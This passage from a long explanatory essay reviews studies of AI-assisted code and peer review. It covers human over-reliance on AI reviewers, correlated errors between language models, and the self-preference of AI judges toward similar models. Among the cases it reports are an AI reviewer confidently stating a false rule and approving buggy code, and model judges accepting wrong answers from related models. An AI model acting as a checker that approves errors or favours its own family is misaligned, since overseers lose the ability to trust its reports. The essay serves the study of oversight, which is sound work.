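The result still doesn't give a conditional miss rate. Suppose the critic catches 80 of 100 severe bugs. If contractors delete five correct comments and add five bugs that the critic missed, the final reviews contain 80 bugs, the same number as if contractors had changed nothing. Contractors miss 75% of the bugs the critic missed in the first case and 100% in the second. McAleese and colleagues did not report, in the paper or its appendix, how often contractors caught a bug that CriticGPT had missed.

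The measure of comprehensiveness also has a gap. The raters came from the same pool of contractors as the people who wrote the reviews. They saw a description of the known bug, but if a program contained another bug that all of them overlooked, nobody's score went down.

In a harder test described in the appendix, contractors saw two solutions to a competitive programming problem, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Critiques of both solutions did not significantly help them choose. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, and the researchers thought that a critic with a single attempt could not spot the bugs in ChatGPT's failed solutions. The contractors' accuracy also fell steeply as the problems became harder, which suggests that humans and the model struggled with the same problems.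 The test couldn't show whether a critic's failure to flag a bug leads people to approve a faulty program, since the contractors knew that one of the two solutions was wrong.

CriticGPT found problems that people had missed. The researchers ran it on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second contractors who worked without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. Some of this gap probably reflects selection, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed a fluent critique that described a problem that wasn't there.

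### Twenty-nine developers and three kinds of review

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment with 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, each with a Java and a Python version. About two-thirds to three-quarters of the issues, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. The rest were functional defects.

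The developers produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked without an AI review. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that an AI had produced it.

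| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Review listing every planted issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | – | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues the developer kept (mean) | – | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time spent (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
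| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

On average, developers kept 89% of the issues that ChatGPT raised in a review. When the supplied review was entirely correct, they kept practically all of it. This supports the assumption in the earlier 1,000-error example that a reviewer accepts every correct flag, at least when the flags are as easy to confirm as these.

With ChatGPT's help, developers reported more issues but did not find more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the issues' severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, the additional ones that unassisted developers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's additional ones averaged 1.6. Tufano and colleagues concluded that the AI review led developers to report more minor issues but did not help them find additional severe ones. ChatGPT missed, for example, a severe bug in which a conversion to hexadecimal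 used base 8 instead of 16. The severity ratings are fairly rough because the two raters agreed only weakly.

The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant. Developers who had a complete list of the planted issues felt barely more confident than those who typically found half of them. As with Dissanayake and colleagues' participants, the developers' confidence was a poor indicator of how much they had missed.

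Developers who started from ChatGPT's review commented on 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those without an AI review. Tufano and colleagues inferred that an AI review draws developers' attention to the places it mentions and away from the rest of the program.

Some of this overlap would have occurred however widely the reviewers searched, though, because everyone who reviewed a given program in the second condition received the same comments from ChatGPT and kept most of them. They also kept searching, and added an average of 4.7 issues of their own. Developers working alone found 7.7, but ChatGPT had presumably already listed some of the issues that the assisted reviewers would have found. The similarity still matters to a company that requires two people to approve each change, because the second approval adds less protection if both people start from the same AI review.

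### How much of this was reliance?

Of every 100 issues planted in the experiment, ChatGPT's reviews contained about 42 and the developers' final reviews about 50. If the developers kept all 42, they found only about eight of the other 58, so they missed about 86% of the issues ChatGPT had missed. This estimate is rough because the 42 is a mean and the 50 is a median.

The reliance effect also depends on how many of those 58 issues the unassisted developers missed. They found about 50 of the 100 issues. If they were as good at finding the issues ChatGPT missed as the ones it caught, they missed half of the 58, and the reliance effect was about 36 percentage points. If they instead found all 42 issues ChatGPT caught, they found only eight of the rest, the same number as the assisted developers, and the reliance effect was zero.

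An effect of zero is unlikely, because unassisted developers would have to find nearly everything that ChatGPT found. Some reliance therefore seems probable, but shared difficulty could account for much of the 86%. Tufano and colleagues attributed the small number of additional finds to the influence of the AI's review, which is plausible but goes further than their published comparison supports. They released their data, so it should be possible to count how often assisted and unassisted developers found each issue that ChatGPT missed, though with only 24 reviews in each condition the estimate would be imprecise.

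None of the studies of AI-assisted code review covered here reports a conditional miss rate, either for reviewers using the assistant or for comparable reviewers without it. Si and colleagues' small fact-checking experiment comes closer, but its participants judged claims rather than code.

Newer critics may miss different errors. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a Claude model caught five textbook boundary bugs in every run, so a current assistant might well catch the charity's missing 31 December. Detection rates for bugs that required specialist knowledge ranged from 0% to 100%. For one of these bugs, all five AI reviews objected to something else and declared the program correct. People may often miss such errors too, since McAleese and colleagues said their contractors missed bugs partly because they lacked specialist knowledge.

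### Studies of working developers

Developers usually submit a change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues review before merging it into the shared code. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) had ten employees of the Swedish company WirelessCar each review two pull requests. An AI assistant supplied a summary and a list of possible problems at the start of one review, and only answered questions during the other.

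The participants generally preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large or unfamiliar changes. One worried that focusing on the AI's suggestions might make them "miss something else." Another guessed that the tool might reduce missed issues from ten to two. Both could be right, as in the earlier example of an improved assistant. The researchers observed the sessions and interviewed the participants but did not count missed errors.

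The preference for AI help with unfamiliar code is understandable but risky. Reviewers most need an explanation when they don't know the code, but that is also when they are least able to notice what the AI has left out. One participant said they would let the AI do most of the work on small, low-risk changes, which makes more sense if the changes really are low-risk.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarizes a larger industrial study of 4,335 pull requests. Developers acted on many of the automated comments but complained that others were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average. How often developers act on comments is evidence only about the errors an assistant catches, not the ones it misses.

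Eye tracking could show whether reviewers skip code that an assistant has left unflagged. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used it to study a related question, how people review code labelled as AI-generated. They had 32 software practitioners review four Python files in which labels attributed some passages to a fictional AI tool. People had written all the code, and the researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw it without one.

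Participants looked at labeled passages longer, by up to 60% for more complex code. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, stayed about the same. The label also showed the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen participants used the prompt in their review, so some of the extra time may have gone into comparing it with the code. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them.

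The experiment suggests that programmers don't give code less attention just because an AI wrote it. However, the experiment didn't include an AI review assistant, and a reviewer who distrusts the model that wrote the code may still trust the system that checks it.

Records of real pull requests are harder to interpret. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that people merged more than half of agent-written pull requests without human review in mid-2025. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the 14% typical of human-written ones. But the paper also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both findings can be true if more changes get a human review while each review becomes less demanding.

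The result also depends on who counts as a reviewer. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had asked the agent to write the code examined it, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agent-written code gets more independent review than human-written code if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author.

### OpenAI's report on its own reviewer

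*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. It automatically reviewed every pull request at OpenAI, and by October 2025 it also handled more than 100,000 a day from outside the company. Unlike CriticGPT, it could search the whole codebase and run programs.

The developers deliberately let it miss somewhat more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They wanted comments that maximize

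P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

This formula doesn't account for how developers respond when the reviewer makes no comment. If the reviewer withholds an uncertain but correct comment, a bug goes unflagged, and developers who have learned that its comments are usually right may be more likely to assume that code without a comment is correct. But withholding uncertain comments also reduces false alarms, which leaves developers more time to look for bugs themselves. The number of bugs that both the reviewer and the developers miss could rise or fall, and OpenAI's post doesn't report measuring it.

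The AI reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests, so they evidently don't follow every suggestion. But the other 64% of Codex's pull requests received no comment, and the figures don't show how many bugs those contained or how carefully anyone read them.

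Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance "a serious risk" and warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. In a 2025 talk with the same title, Trębacz said people had already begun to rely on the AI's review as their means of verification. OpenAI was monitoring how often problems still got through, and she said that over-reliance was not yet a prominent problem. The post also reports that fewer merged changes needed bug fixes later, without giving figures. That is encouraging, but someone has to find a bug before it can be fixed, and the bugs that are hardest to notice may take longest to appear in this count.

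Trębacz also recalled thinking that one of the AI's comments was wrong and discovering only after an hour's work that it was right. A busier developer might have dismissed the comment and left the bug in place, even though the assistant had caught it. The contractors who filtered CriticGPT's comments may also have dismissed correct ones, which is another reason their overall results can't show how many new bugs they found.

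The researchers tested how many known bugs the AI reviewer could find, using problems that an earlier version had reported and people had confirmed. They acknowledged that this limited the test to issues people had already identified. The test excluded any bug the earlier version had missed, so a new version with the same blind spots could still score highly.

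## Assistants that share training or family with the model they check

CriticGPT, which started from the same model as ChatGPT, and OpenAI's Codex reviewer both checked code written by closely related models. A developer's most capable critic may well be its own best model. But a critic that tends to make the same mistakes as the model it checks will miss more of that model's errors than its record on other bugs would suggest.

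In the earlier example of 1,000 errors, the assistant missed 200, and the reviewer who relied on it also missed 170 of those. If the assistant shared blind spots with the model it checks and missed 300 errors instead, a reviewer who relied on it just as much would also miss 255 of them.

### How two models come to share errors

Language models learn mainly from text collected from the web, and competing companies collect many of the same pages. If those pages contain a lot of code that leaves out the last day of a period, models from several companies may learn to write such code and fail to flag it in review. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four model families, when asked about 300 writing systems, departed from the expected answers in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The paper attributes this to shared web text, which is plausible, but it did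 not test the explanation by varying the training text.

Two models may also share a base model that a developer has trained further in different ways. Mistakes the base model learned can survive in both. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that two of Meta's Llama models, one of which could also process images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. One would expect this if Meta had built the image model on a related text model.

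Developers sometimes train one model on text that another model wrote, and the new model can pick up the older one's mistakes. Models from different companies can come to share mistakes this way without anyone outside the companies knowing. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no public statement connecting the two models, and the cause is unknown.

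Feedback can have a similar effect. If raters at two companies approve code with date bugs, both companies' models will still write such bugs after training.

Even models with nothing in common would tend to fail on the same hard questions, so overlapping errors are weak evidence of common training unless related models share more errors than unrelated ones.

### How often models agree on a wrong answer

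Kim and colleagues made this comparison with two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. HuggingFace's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions they both got wrong.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
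| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement expected from random choice among wrong options | 13% | 33% |
| Added agreement if the models share a developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added agreement if they share a base architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

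The last three rows come from a regression, which estimates each factor's contribution while holding the others fixed. Models of similar size also agreed more often.

An assistant misses more errors when it tends to choose the same wrong answers as the model it checks. Suppose the model gets 100 questions wrong, and the assistant answers each question itself and flags any difference. It gets 50 right and flags those. On the other 50, it flags the error, for a bad reason, only when it chooses a different wrong answer. If it picked at random among three wrong options, it would miss about 17 of the 100 errors. If it agreed with the model 60% of the time when both were wrong, it would miss 30.

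On Helm, accuracy mattered much more than a shared developer. A company that replaces its own leading model with a competitor's equally accurate one may therefore remove only a small part of the overlap. The choice of family mattered more on HuggingFace, where a shared developer and architecture together added about 14 points.

Some of the agreement probably reflects faulty questions. Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the answers of 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 difficult multiple-choice questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the answer key marked wrong. In six of those cases, the key was mistaken or more than one option was correct.

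Faulty questions could also make accurate models look more alike than they are. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty questions account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. But Bradley considered these questions exceptional, and every pair among the 37 models agreed on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Kim and colleagues also note that some wrong answers are closer to being right than others. Two capable models might both choose the most tempting one even if they had learned from different text.

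### Measuring similarity without rewarding accuracy

Two models that are each right 95% of the time will agree on most questions simply because they are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

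To get the observed agreement on a question, one multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option and adds up the products. Averaging these sums over all questions gives the overall observed agreement. If only the models' final answers are known, observed agreement is the share of questions on which those answers match.

Expected agreement is the figure for two models that have the same accuracies but err independently:

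expected agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1)

*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities the models give to the correct option, and *n* is the number of options in a question. The formula assumes that an independent model spreads its errors evenly over the wrong options. The similarity is zero when the models agree as often as independent models would, and its maximum is one.

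For example, suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Their expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/3, or about 0.413. Suppose also that both are right on 50 questions and both are wrong on 30, and that they choose the same wrong option on 20 of those 30. They then agree on 70 questions, so their similarity is (0.70 − 0.413) / (1 − 0.413), or about 0.49.

If the models had chosen the same wrong option on only 10 of the 30, as chance would predict, their similarity would still be 0.32, because they would still tend to get the same questions wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure would show no excess agreement in that case, because it depends only on which wrong option the models choose.

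Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from HuggingFace's leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models.

Harder questions increased similarity only slightly, so Goel and colleagues did not think difficulty explained the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which fits the idea that similar feedback makes models more alike. Comparing only models from different developers reduces the influence of shared base models, but one company can still train its models on another's output.

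Kim and colleagues also found that accurate models share more errors. The two papers' agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem, because both used the same HuggingFace leaderboard and any faulty questions in it would affect both results.

### When similar models check each other

A model that would make a mistake itself may still notice it when checking someone else's work. An assistant that would have written the charity's date condition wrongly might spot the error when comparing the condition with the words "through 31 December". We therefore need experiments in which models check answers to show that similarity leads to missed errors.

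Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers to MMLU-Pro questions from 39 models. The judges decided whether each answer was correct without seeing an answer key. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model. Yet on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

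If the models' written answers were no more accurate than their multiple-choice answers, the judge accepted at least 30 wrong answers per 100 from its small relative and at least 16 from the Llama model. Across all the judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65).

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that language models favour their own writing. Goel and colleagues extended this finding of *self-preference* to models that resemble the judge. But this preference matters for shared misses only if it makes the judge accept errors. A judge could also score a similar model higher because it wrongly rejects fewer of that model's correct answers.

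In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities. They had 37 models solve problems from nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, school mathematics and graduate-level science, and then judge whether solutions were correct. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from models whose solutions more closely resembled their own.

The same paper measures a checker's usefulness by subtracting the solver's accuracy from the share of accepted answers that are right. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. For the strongest models, the gain was largest when they checked answers from another model family, smaller within their own family, and close to zero when they checked their own answers. More capable models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves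 or other models in their family.

Part of the reason may be that these models had already checked their work. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of the solutions by Qwen3 and 73% of those by DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% for two older families. An error left in a Qwen3 solution has often survived a check by Qwen3 already, so another check by the same model is unlikely to catch it.

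Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as different families, although they come from the same developer, so the cross-family averages may understate how much an unrelated checker helps. Checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions of fact. A Sudoku solution is much easier to verify than to find, but checking a fact takes about the same knowledge as recalling it.

### Models from 2026

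The comparisons by Kim, Goel and Lu and their colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) included some newer models in a small exploratory test, which compared OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 four-option, graduate-level science questions.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, compared with about five expected by chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a similar result, matching GPT-4.1 on ten of 15 shared errors. Claude Opus 4.7 matched GPT-4.1 on six of 12, which was not clearly above chance. The calculation allowed for models' tendency to favour certain option letters, but Ding warned that some of the questions may have had wrong answer keys.

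Ding also tested asking one model the same question many times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts on most of the science questions, and those consistent answers were wrong 48% of the time. A reviewer who reruns an assistant and gets the same all-clear each time therefore learns little about whether the all-clear is correct.

Forecasting results also suggest that models from different companies make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It says the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. This comparison warrants caution because the human figures come from earlier research and correlated errors need not reflect shared beliefs. For example, two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated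 errors.

### What a second family adds

A developer who replaces a related assistant with one from another company changes the assistant's ability as well as its family. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) shows how much that can matter. In the study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 wrote programs, and each then reviewed and revised its own drafts and the other's.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
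|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Codex | 21 | 6 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 | 5 |
| Claude | Claude | 3 | 3 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 | 13 |

Claude reviewed Codex's drafts somewhat better than Codex did. When Codex reviewed Claude's drafts, it fixed no more programs than Claude did when reviewing its own work, and it broke ten more. Claude was the stronger programmer on these tasks, so Codex's different blind spots did not make up for its lower ability.

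In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 samples, a mix of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and then plant five errors in each. Two separate Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review together found 85.

GPT-5.4 found more errors on its own than Claude did, which may explain some of the apparently large benefit from mixing families. Its review in the mixed pair found 64 errors, while the three rounds of Claude reviews found 56, 37 and 29. On the 145 errors for which Song could make the comparison, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 and a mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain. The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because an automatic program compared the reviews with Korean descriptions of the errors and many of Claude's reviews were in English.

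The two models in the mixed pair missed the same errors more often than chance would predict. Claude missed 94 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86. If their misses had been unrelated, about 54 errors would have escaped both, but 65 did. Adding a reviewer from another family still caught many additional errors.

Planted errors are also a poor test of the effect of shared training. Song's logs indicate that Claude planted the errors deliberately, so it recognized them as errors, at least while planting them. The errors most likely to get past a related assistant are those the overseen model makes without recognizing them as errors. Lu and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about shared blind spots because the answers contained the models' own mistakes, though it tested answers to benchmark questions instead of code review.

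A fair test also has to measure how much a second review by the same model would add. In one code review, *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) found that Codex and Claude each reported problems the other had not. The paper warns against attributing the difference to model family, because two runs of one model might also have reported different problems. In Song's data, two reviews by the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, while reviews by different models shared 37–46%. Some of that gap may come from differences in how many problems each model reported.

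*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement among models from other families was better at selecting correct answers than a single model judging its own answers, on all seven benchmarks. The comparison set several models against one, so it doesn't separate the benefit of using other families from the benefit of having more votes.

#### One hundred errors in psychology papers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested a larger range of systems. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then reviewed the papers, as did two commercial reviewing tools.

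The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the weakest caught 30. The general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the commercial tools raised the total to 93. Litvak ran the general-purpose models on the papers three more times and reports finding no additional errors. Most of the gain from pooling therefore seems to come from differences between systems, though some of the systems were versions of the same model.

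All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. For one of them, Litvak had removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, experimental conditions and exclusions, along with the information about preregistration (a public record of a study's plan, made in advance). Without these, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and reported only those that worked.

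If the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking had missed errors independently, the expected number escaping all of them would have been about 0.015, far below the actual seven. This gap does not show that shared training caused the misses. A deletion leaves no false sentence for a reviewer to point to, so it may be hard for any model to catch, and perhaps for people too. Litvak did not test human reviewers on the same papers.

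The totals are also not an estimate of how many errors such systems would miss in ordinary papers. Litvak's first set of errors was too easy, so he made them subtler, partly by deleting text. An AI system matched the reviews to the planted errors, and he checked only some of its decisions by hand.

Pooling reviews also gives the human reviewer more to read. The 11 systems produced 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper. Many were presumably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. Between them, the systems caught 93 errors, but this would protect readers only if someone picked those errors out of the comments.

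#### Five specialist bugs and four models

In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, Zietsman (2026) tested four AI reviewers on bugs that required specialist knowledge. One of them, Amazon Q, ran on a Claude model that Amazon had trained further. Each reviewer checked five short functions five times, and each function had one planted bug. The table shows how many of the five reviews caught each bug.

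| What the bug got wrong | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the "gas day" in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes can be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity charges | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex missed the same two bugs, so adding Codex to Claude would not have caught another. Gemini would have caught one of them, the fuel bug. The function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and in all five reviews Claude stated the swapped values as the official rule and declared the code correct. A human reviewer who didn't know the rule would have been confidently given a false reason to approve the code.

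Amazon Q missed the ship-number bug every time even though Claude Sonnet 4.6 always caught it, so related models don't always have the same blind spots. Zietsman used only five bugs, selected to test the argument that AI reviewers share errors, so these counts can't show how often adding a reviewer from a second model family helps. Repeating the reviews shows how consistently a model handles one bug, but it doesn't add to the sample of bugs.

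Small clues in the code also mattered. One function contained an unused line that hinted at the intended time calculation. After Zietsman removed it, the number of Amazon Q reviews that caught the bug fell from five to two. In an earlier experiment, Zietsman had to rewrite the functions' descriptions because they stated the specialist rules outright, which let the reviewer compare the code with the description.

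Giving an assistant the relevant rule may help more than switching to one from a different model family. Suppose a charity's handbook says that a cheque counts as a gift on the day someone posts it, but the program that records its gifts uses the day the cheque arrives. If the rule appears only in the handbook, no model can learn it from the web, and assistants from several companies may all approve the program.

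*We Fixed the Scorer First* cites a simulation of 2,880 scenarios. When different models voted after reading the same evidence, they approved 62.9% of risky proposals, compared with 22.9% when the evidence came from independent sources.

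## When human and AI errors differ enough for a team to beat both

Two models have usually learned from much of the same text, so a second model often repeats the first one's mistakes. A human reviewer learned in other ways and may know things that weren't in any model's training text, such as the rule in the charity's handbook. Her mistakes may therefore overlap less with an assistant's than another model's would.

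*Complementarity* means that a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Improving on the human is easier. As *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out, a person can do that by always following an AI that is more accurate than she is. But then, ethical and legal reasons aside, it is unclear why she should be involved. For the team to beat both, she has to be right in some of the cases where the AI is wrong, and the team needs some way to tell which cases those are.

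### How large a gap a team can bridge

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when adding a person's answers to an AI's improves the result. They had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bears, boats and ovens, and ran five image-recognition programs on the same photographs. People rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and the programs gave a probability for every category. Nobody saw anyone else's answers, and a statistical model later combined the answers two at a time.

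The model assumes that each party gives every category a score and tends to pick the highest. A party's *signal* is how far the correct category's score exceeds the others on average, measured in standard deviations. The correlation ρ describes how far the random parts of two parties' scores move together. If it is high, the same photographs mislead both. With *h* for the human's signal and *m* for the AI's, the best possible combination has a signal *s* given by:

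*s*² = (*h*² + *m*² − 2ρ*hm*) / (1 − ρ²)

With two possible answers, accuracy is the share of a standard normal distribution below *s*/√2, where *s* is the signal. An AI that is right 90% of the time has a signal of about 1.81, and a person who is right 85% of the time has one of about 1.47.

Steyvers and colleagues did not count it as complementarity if the pair merely beat each of its members. It also had to beat two people and two AIs, since anyone who wants a second opinion could get one of the same kind. In their theoretical predictions they used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a program, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two programs, which roughly matched the data. For an AI that is right 90% of the time on a two-answer question, the formula gives these results:

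| Second opinion | Accuracy alone | Correlation with the AI | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another AI | 90% | 0.71 | 91.7% |
| A person | 90% | 0.33 | 94.2% |
| A person | 85% | 0.33 | 92.5% |
| A person | 75% | 0.33 | 90.5% |
| A person | 75% | 0 | 92.6% |

The person has to be right about 82% of the time to help the team more than a second AI that is right 90% of the time. If her errors were unrelated to the AI's, 70% would be enough. Similarly, when the team starts with a person who is right 90% of the time, an AI has to be right about 84% of the time to help more than a second person.

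These figures assume that both parties reveal how sure they are. If they give only yes-or-no verdicts, the best policy when they disagree is usually to side with whoever is right more often, and the pair then does no better than that party alone. Confidence also mattered when Steyvers and colleagues used 16 categories. Ignoring both parties' confidence lowered the pairs' accuracy from 93.3% to 90.1% on the least distorted photographs and from 74.8% to 67.4% on the most distorted.

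This experiment used an older kind of image classifier, and the correlations may be quite different for language models and code. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* has since adapted the method to language models.

### What human and AI peer reviewers find

Scientific peer review is closer to code review, because nobody tells the reviewers where to look. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the journals' own, and the AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms.

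The researchers treated two criticisms as the same if they made the same objection to the same part of the paper. A second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's criticisms, and a single AI raised 27.1%. All three AIs together raised 46.3%. They raised about 59% of the human criticisms that the scientists considered correct, significant and well supported.

About 26% of the AIs' criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, although they were less often highly significant than those the human reviewers also raised.

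A single AI was therefore about as different from a human reviewer as another human was. In the photograph experiment, by contrast, people resembled one another more than they resembled the programs. This may be because everyone who sorted photographs answered the same question, while reviewers can criticize dozens of things in a paper, and even two specialists mostly choose different ones. The AIs' choices were much more alike. When the researchers compared individual criticisms, 20.9% of pairs from two AIs matched, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two people and 5.1% of pairs from a person and an AI.

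People and AIs agreed more about where to look than about what was wrong. For 64.2% of a human reviewer's criticisms, an AI commented on the same part of the paper, but it made the same objection for only 27.1%. If the same is true of code, an assistant will often flag the right lines for the wrong reason. A reviewer who checks only the stated reason could dismiss the flag and miss the bug.

These percentages are not miss rates, because nobody knows how many flaws the papers contained, and the AIs, limited to five criticisms each, may have detected problems they didn't report. The researchers used a language model to identify matching criticisms. It agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 test pairs, and the researchers corrected their estimates for its errors.

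Planting errors in papers would give researchers a known total to measure against. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in papers from eight fields for *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, and the best AI system caught 71.6% of the planted errors. But the benchmark compares AI systems only with one another, so it can't show how many of the errors that system missed would have been caught by a person.

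### Teams in which the person decides

In the photograph and peer-review studies, researchers compared or combined judgments that people and AIs had made separately. But a reviewer with an assistant normally sees its answer before she makes her final judgment.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, the teams did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The 0.64 figure may be too high, because the researchers found signs that studies showing an improvement over people alone were more likely to be published.

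The average combines two opposite results. When people were better at the task than the AI, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but it did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and co-workers that used the same design for different tasks. When classifying bird pictures, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%.

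If people and AI had erred independently, at least one of them would have been right about 95% of the bird pictures and 88% of the hotel reviews. The bird teams came within five points of that ceiling, while the hotel teams fell 19 points short. To benefit from different errors, the person has to recognize which answer is right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. Giving people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference on average.

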